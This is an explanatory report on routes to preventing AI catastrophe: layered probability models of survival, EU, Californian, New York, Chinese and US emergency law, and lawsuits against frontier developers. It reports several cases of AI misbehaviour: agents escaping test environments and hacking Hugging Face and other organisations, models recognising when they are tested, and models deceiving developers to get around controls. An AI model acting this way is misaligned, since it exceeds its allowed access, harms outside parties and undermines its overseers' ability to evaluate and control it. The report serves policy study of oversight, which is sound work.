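# Pathways to Avoiding AI Catastrophe: Law, Outside Intervention and Global Prohibition

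## What are the routes to avoiding an AI catastrophe, and what does each require?

An AI catastrophe would be the death or disempowerment of millions of people or more, up to human extinction, caused by AI systems or by people using them. One way to prevent it is to make AI systems safe by design. Another is to stop dangerous systems, either before anyone builds them or while they run. Courts and regulators could do this by enforcing laws against developers. An outside party could also intervene: another state, a guardian AI (an AI system tasked with preventing other dangerous ones), or, in a small part of the philosophical literature, God or aliens. Or governments could agree on a worldwide prohibition, an indefinite legal ban on developing AI beyond a stated level. A pause or moratorium would be a temporary version of this ban.

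### Models, training and compute

These proposals mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of ability. Developers build these models with deep learning instead of writing out their behaviour as rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, the model processes enormous numbers of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of these weights can run the model on suitable hardware, a process called inference.

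Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold in a law or treaty is an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies.

Training is an attractive place to regulate because few developers have the hundreds of millions of dollars and large stocks of specialised chips needed to build a leading system from scratch. Inference is harder to police because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could on a company's own servers. Bengio and colleagues also report that, since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the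 initial training and from letting models use more computing power when answering. A threshold that counts only the initial training therefore misses more of what makes a system capable than it used to.

The debate focuses mainly on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI for cyberattacks or to make weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes when they cannot stop or correct it. The distinction matters particularly for law, because the threat of prison may deter a terrorist's supplier but would not obviously deter an AI system. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for loss of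 control.

AI systems have become much stronger since then. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. In computer security, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In simulations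 that AISI described in September 2026, Astra also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than OpenAI's previous models.

### Two maps of the routes

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes four "survival stories" in which that happens.

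- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: such systems exist and some have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable those.

"Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten human survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The authors consider a span of a few thousand years, which makes every story harder to sustain. They let readers substitute a lesser catastrophe that kills millions.

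Each route is difficult. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a technical plateau may not arrive, because AI systems could help to improve AI, and may not be enough, because even millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons could be a mortal danger. The results of 2026 show no sign of a plateau. A ban faces disagreement about whether the danger is real, strong incentives to carry on, and a race in which a country that stops alone still bears the risk its rivals create. A ban must also define what it forbids. Governments could forbid anything more capable than present systems, but that boundary is fuzzy. Forbidding all machine learning, or even programming languages, would be clearer but would cost vastly more. Alignment has to overcome competition between humans and machines for resources and control. Oversight must work nearly perfectly for a very long time, because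 small risks add up. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand each year, independent from year to year, the chance over a thousand years is about 63%.

An older scheme, from Turchin, Denkenberger and Green's *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), sorts the possibilities by how many advanced AI systems the world ends up with. They call a safety measure local if it affects one AI system and global if it covers every system anyone might build. A perfectly aligned model in one laboratory is a local solution, and it doesn't stop another laboratory from building a lethal one. They sort the global solutions into four groups. With "no AI", governments ban the technology or something else prevents it. With "one AI", the first superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) stops anyone from creating another. With a "net of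 AIs", many systems hold each other in check and police any that go rogue. With "humans inside AI", people merge with the machines, for example through brain implants or digital copies of human minds.

Turchin and colleagues rejected "no AI" because they thought humanity would lose too much by giving up the benefits, and that the pressure to build AI was too intense for a ban to hold. Enforcement would take a UN agency with the power to use force, which they thought "functionally equivalent to a world government" for the purpose of containing AI. But their alternatives face similar problems, so their argument against "no AI" is partly an argument against any global solution in a world of rival states. By their own account, using an American AI to shut down a Chinese project might be an act of war, and they thought digital copies of minds were technically a long way off.

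A worldwide prohibition is the cultural plateau on one map and the plainest form of "no AI" on the other. Law is harder to place. A statute that forbids training above some level is one country's part of a cultural plateau, while one that makes companies monitor their systems and switch off dangerous ones supports oversight. Neither is a global solution until enough other countries pass similar laws, though Turchin and colleagues suggest that the same law in the most developed countries might stand in for a global ban, with military coalitions enforcing it on smaller states that refuse.

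Outside intervention fits more than one category. If one state wrecks another's data centre before a dangerous model exists, the result is a plateau without a ban. Cappelen and colleagues have no separate heading for this, while Turchin and colleagues put war and sabotage under "no AI". Disabling a system that is already running is oversight, a term Cappelen and colleagues extend to rescue by God or aliens, "a very special case". A guardian AI belongs under "one AI", or under the "net of AIs" if many systems share the work. "Humans inside AI" fits none of the three routes, although Turchin and colleagues think even this would need AI police to prevent the rise of a more powerful system that no longer needed its human parts.

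### Multiplying the layers

The four survival stories also serve as a model of risk. Safety engineers speak of a Swiss cheese model: each protective layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's position to a series of up to four tosses of biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives and the game is over. If it lands tails, humanity must toss the second, and so on; four tails mean destruction. With T, C, A and O for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and a vertical bar for "given that":

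P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

The paper works this out for several imaginary forecasters. Each percentage is the chance that a layer succeeds if the layers before it have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
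| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |

The moderate optimist gives each layer a 50% chance of failing, so the risk of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The pessimist gives each layer a 90% chance of failing and the strong optimist 10%. This ninefold difference per layer becomes a difference of 9⁴, or 6,561 times, in the total risk. The inputs are illustrations, not measurements, but the model can be used to show what a given opinion implies. For instance, someone who puts the chance of a plateau of either kind at 80% must put the combined chance of alignment or oversight at 75% or more to keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think such confidence is hard to justify and conclude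 that the risk is at least 5%.

The formula also gives a rough value for a ban. If the moderate optimist raised their estimate of a ban's chance of success from 50% to 90% and changed nothing else, their estimated chance of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%.

"Changed nothing else" is a large assumption. The formula is sound whether or not the layers are independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier failures. The mistake is to replace a conditional estimate with an estimate of how well the layer works in general. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the promising oversight methods rely on trustworthy AI systems to watch the others, as a guardian AI would. Those methods are useless when oversight is needed, because alignment has already failed by then. The chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the product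 rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If a further kind of oversight depends on a successful ban, and each of the three kinds is equally likely to be the one that works, only a third of the original 50% remains, and the product rises to about 10.4%.

A failed attempt to secure one layer can also weaken others. Grossi imagines a ban that dries up research for some years and then fails, so that people face a powerful AI with outdated methods of control. If a failed ban lowered the chances of alignment and of oversight from 50% to 40% each, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would rise from 6.25% to 9%. The attempt would still be worth making if it raised the chance of a successful ban enough to offset this. A common cause can also undo several layers at once. For example, a race between great powers makes a treaty less likely and leaves developers less time for safety work.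 *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways of failing, points out that techniques with identical failure modes add no protection to one another. In the extreme case, if four layers each fail half the time but always fail together, the risk is 50%.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects in the other direction, pointing out that the four stories may leave out some ways to survive. For example, there could be many rival AI systems, few of them friendly, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. This is close to the "net of AIs". Any omission makes the product too high, so Dung treats the product as an upper bound on the risk. In their published replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that the missing stories would lower the figure by much.

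### Harm that builds up slowly

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises the more basic objection that a technical plateau would not end the danger. She borrows a distinction between decisive and accumulative risks from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is one of an abrupt disaster, like a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as many AI systems spread through politics, markets and armed forces and weaken them, until a modest shock causes a collapse. This could happen without any single system being extremely powerful.

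Vredenburgh's example is banking, where decades of deregulation allowed banks to hold less cash in reserve. For a long time nothing went wrong, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, and the individual shortfalls gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules. By the time trouble became visible, the whole system was fragile. If AI risk builds up in the same way, a ban that waits for a visible accident may come too late, so she recommends testing the resilience of whole systems, as central banks now do with stress tests. She also warns that a law against gambling with grave harm may never apply to any single decision to deploy another AI system, even when the decisions together are reckless, because each one adds very little risk and brings real benefits.

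Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model covers slow harm because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity extinct over several centuries, they say, those systems were powerful enough after all, and the world was never on a technical plateau. This saves the definition, but a plateau must now rule out gradual damage as well as sudden takeover, so anyone who accepts the reply should think a plateau less likely than before. The reply also doesn't solve the practical problem that a ban on systems above a certain level of ability would permit all weaker systems, which are the ones Vredenburgh worries about.

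### Five conditions for stopping a dangerous system

The layered model gives each route some probability of success but doesn't explain what determines it. Humanity needs only one route to succeed, but a route that works by stopping dangerous systems needs five conditions to hold together. If each condition were 80% likely, independently of the rest, all five would hold only about 33% of the time.

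1. Someone must detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. For slow harm there may be no single dangerous model to find.
2. Someone who knows of the danger must have the authority to act on it. A testing institute may lack any power to block a release, and a government's writ stops at its borders.
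3. They must have the means. A court order is worth little without officials who can carry it out, and a shutdown switch is worth little if the system can get round it.
4. They must act in time. Evidence about AI risks arrives slowly while abilities grow fast, and early action may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".
5. The action must reach every place where someone could build or run the system. Closing one laboratory fails this test if a rival carries on elsewhere, or if copies of the weights are already in circulation.

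## Can laws already in force stop a dangerous AI system?

Laws already in force could keep some dangerous AI systems off the market, but they do little about a system that a company is still training or uses only internally. In December 2026 the European Union had the strongest regulatory powers. China could suspend AI services offered to the public. California could demand reports and sue for penalties, and New York's similar law had not yet taken effect. The US president has emergency powers that might reach further, though Congress wrote them for other purposes.

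### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security or society, so it includes harms far less severe than the death of millions.

A model falls into this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes this once training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold after about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of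 reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. These rules still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights.

Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of such models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
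- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

A code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, adds details such as a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act itself sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, simplified other parts of the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

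### From suspicion to restriction

Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it does so through its AI Office. A case might start with an incident report, an alert from the scientific panel or a tip from an employee. The Commission announced a secure channel for such tips in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office would then have these steps available:

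1. It can talk to the developer informally. The European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.
2. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Each request sets its own deadline, and a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.
3. Under Article 92, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the company's answers were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
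4. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the article doesn't make this depend on an evaluation. A company normally has at least ten working days to comment first, under general EU rules on product enforcement that the Act adopts.
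5. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses one of these requests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, can give evaluators access to a model's weights, the servers that host it and anything else the company's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logs so that the company can't watch the tests. Official evaluations are still less informative when a model detects signs that it is being tested.

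The same regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as forbidding a company to put a model on the market. The regulation sets no waiting period, so an order could come within days. However, the Commission must also find prima facie that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence is convincing on its face. A company might challenge the power to order interim measures, because it appears in this procedural regulation and not in the articles of the Act that set out the steps above.

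Most of the deadlines protect the company. For example, it has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Commission has no deadline for finishing an evaluation or ordering a recall. It also has few staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that only 40 people in the office worked on AI safety.

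### The first test of these powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story on 14 October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, added the Commission's public statements. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, including whether developers test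 models in environments that the models can't break out of. She did not name the companies. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open them in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This pace may be reasonable for an inquiry into past conduct, but it would be far too slow if a system were still breaking into other networks. The law does not require this delay, because the Commission can act before it opens proceedings.

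### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models in research or prototyping. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argues that OpenAI's incident probably falls outside the duty to report because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He calls this a structural gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts it with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

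The Commission could point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading is plausible, but a company could answer that the duty covers development only for models it goes on to release. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. However, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, and an agent that breaks out of a test by accident doesn't fit that description well. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale at the time, because the exemption covers only work done before release.

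Companies often use finished models inside their own business. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explained that a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. On this reading, a developer whose engineers use a frontier model to write code may already have to follow the Act's rules for that model.

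Pistillo (2025) examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and considers the question open. Another exemption, Article 2(6), covers models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim this exemption for a model it uses only to design better models. It could also host and use the model outside the EU, since the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the Union.

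The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle these disputes. If the Court reads the exemptions broadly, the EU will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

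SB 53 is clearer than the EU's law about internal use. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, so officials may learn of problems that a company would rather not disclose.

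SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most incidents on its list involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that hacked another company without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might not count.

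Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. No official can use the law to halt training, switch off a model or delay its release.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It largely follows SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature's leaders dropped that ban from the final version, leaving a law about disclosure.

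### China

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. But the measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, and they expressly exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

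China's separate research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, require outside experts to review certain risky projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at stake. An ethics committee can suspend or end a project it has approved, but the committee usually belongs to the institution doing the research, so this is a weak check on a company determined to go ahead. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows the State Council, the country's cabinet, to approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major emergency. Those limits might isolate a dangerous system but would not switch it off.

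The Chinese government could probably do more than its written rules provide for. In November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the record share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and one day after regulators summoned its founder, Jack Ma. The case suggests that a Chinese company would have little time or opportunity to contest an order from the country's leaders, although finding and stopping every copy of a model is harder than blocking a share sale.

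### Emergency powers in the United States

No U.S. federal law gives an agency a general power to halt a dangerous AI model, though members of Congress have proposed bills that would. An administration that wanted to act at once would have to adapt an older emergency law.

One candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put defence orders first. A president could try to use it to divert computing power away from a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring developers to report information is a much smaller step than closing a project. The act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

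The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property and block transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the property or transaction must involve a foreign interest, so the law would work better against a foreign developer, or an American developer's dealings with foreigners, than against a purely domestic project. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities, but it requires a state or threat of war, and a court would have to decide whether a data centre is such a facility.

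Courts can overturn an emergency order that goes further than the law allows. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. An order to close an AI laboratory would be open to the same objection, although delaying the laboratory's work by eight weeks might be valuable in an emergency.

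| Law | Halt training? | Halt internal use? | Halt release? | Penalties or other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Disputed | Yes, in the EU | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
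| Chinese AI and ethics rules | Some projects, through ethics review | Some projects, through ethics review | Yes, for public services | Warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws |
| US emergency powers | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Depend on the statute |

### A dangerous model inside a company

Suppose a large company in California has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses the model only to help its own researchers, some of whom work in Paris. An employee tells the EU's AI Office and California's attorney general that the model can design a pathogen capable of killing millions. The company disputes this and keeps using the model.

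The AI Office would first have to decide whether the Act applies. The researchers in Paris would help its case, but the company would probably claim the research exemption. If the office went ahead, it could demand information on the first day. If it then allowed two weeks for the answer, two more to arrange access, four for the evaluation and two for the company's comments, the Commission could tell the company to reduce the risk after ten weeks. Only the comment period reflects a legal minimum, but the total is not pessimistic. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, about ten weeks passed between the start of the Commission's powers and the first public reports of its formal requests.

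It is unclear whether the Commission could order the company to switch the model off. Article 93 mentions reducing risks, restricting sales, withdrawal and recall, but not ending internal use. If the company refused to cooperate, the Commission would need at least another three weeks before it could impose a fine. Interim measures would be quicker, but the Commission would need evidence that the company had broken a duty, for instance by failing to assess the danger. The measure the regulation mentions, keeping a model off the market, would also not affect a company that had no plans to sell it. At most, the company might have to end the Paris office's access to the model, but it could keep using the model in California.

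California's attorney general could investigate whether the company had ignored its own safety plan or lied about the risk. If it had, the state could sue for a penalty, but the case might last months or years while the model kept running. The model's ability to design a pathogen would not alone count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt. The company's next routine summary of its internal risks might be three months away. New York could do nothing under the RAISE Act until January, and after that it could seek only reports and penalties.

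If the company were Chinese, the rules on generative AI would not apply, because it offers nothing to the public. An ethics committee could suspend the project if the rules on risky research covered it. Senior officials could also order the company to stop, perhaps within days.

In the United States, a president who believed the employee could sign an emergency order on the day the warning arrived, if officials could find a law that allowed it. A judge could still block the order. The company's managers could switch the model off in minutes, so officials in any of these places would probably begin by asking them to.

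## Can lawsuits and liability stop dangerous AI development?

A court could order a company to stop developing AI models. Plaintiffs in several suits filed in 2026 have requested such orders, and those suits were still pending in mid-November. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, works more indirectly, by giving companies a financial reason to be careful. That reason is weakest for the worst harms, because no company could pay for them.

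### Injunctions and damages

A court can order a defendant to do something or stop doing it, which is called an injunction. It can also award damages, which are money for harm the defendant has already caused. To win damages, a claimant must usually prove an actual injury, show that the defendant caused it and give a legal reason why the defendant should pay. Claimants can't normally collect damages just for being exposed to a risk, including the risk of a future catastrophe.

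A court can issue an injunction before any harm occurs. The claimant must show that the threat is real and that money could not repair the damage. Money could not repair human extinction, so the dispute is about whether the threat is real. A judge can also grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case goes on. Federal courts grant one only if irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. California's courts weigh the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, so a very grave threat can partly make up for a weaker case. Even so, a judge may hesitate to close a business over a 1% chance of disaster, even though the expected harm could be enormous.

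Courts have been sceptical of such claims before. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in Hawaii because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, partly because speculative fear of future harm did not give the plaintiffs a right to sue. Claimants against AI companies have better evidence, because the people running the companies have described the danger themselves.

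### The San Francisco suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

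- using AI systems to build better ones, known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to create superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that may escape their developers' control.

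The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety.

Private claimants can't win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so the nonprofits don't have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe in dollars. But to sue, they must have lost money or property themselves. Swenson reports that they say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the spending wasn't just the cost of suing.

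Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered only days later. It also cites an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are good evidence that developers sometimes lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the harm so far has been small.

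The other evidence is what the companies' leaders have said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction". A company's own statements can generally be used against it in court, but not automatically against the other defendants. Some of the statements are also old. The nonprofits quote a February 2015 essay in which Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but OpenAI wasn't founded until that December. Amodei's estimate is recent, but it covers the future of AI as a whole, not just Anthropic's part in it.

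The nonprofits face other difficulties:

- **Intent.** Hacking laws usually require a person to act knowingly or intentionally. A judge would have to decide whether a company breaks such a law when its agent hacks someone and no employee wanted it to. The nuisance claim may avoid this problem.
- **The role of courts.** California judges can decline an unfair competition case that would make them settle complex questions of economic policy. The companies could argue that the state's legislature has already chosen how to regulate frontier models, through SB 53, and chose not to ban them.
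- **Security.** A private claimant who wins a preliminary injunction in California must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. For a freeze on five leading developers, the bond could run to billions of dollars. An injunction after a full trial needs no bond, but the trial might be years away.
- **Reach.** An order would bind only the defendants and those acting with them. Chinese developers and other American companies could continue.

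Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to answer a complaint after they receive it, so the answers were not due before mid-December.

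### Suits by the states

Florida has asked for a narrower order, which a judge might find easier to grant. The state sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing development without safeguards approved by a third party. The argument, described in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), again rests on public nuisance. Florida cites the summer's hacking incidents and a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, that loss of control could come "in the very near term". Unlike a nonprofit, a state doesn't have to show that it lost money, and a Florida judge can excuse it from posting a bond. However, no official body exists to approve the safeguards, so the judge would have to choose a third party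 to do it or supervise the company directly.

OpenAI answered that it had paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion did not cause this pause, which Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* two days before Florida filed. Public pressure and the company's own concerns had worked faster than the court, but the company could still end the pause when it chose.

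In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that the states want financial penalties and a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If a judge took "ensure" literally, the order might amount to a ban, because nobody has a method that guarantees alignment.

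Lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow development together, which the users consider an illegal restraint of competition. A company that stops alone doesn't run this risk, but it may lose business to its rivals.

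### Negligence and strict liability

Most American claims for accidental harm depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $1 million security check would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, it would prevent $5 million in expected harm, so a careful company would make the check.

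This test works badly when nobody knows how to make a system safe, because the claimant must usually point to something the company should have done differently. A developer could take every known precaution and still create a large risk, and courts seldom ask whether a careful company would have built the model at all.

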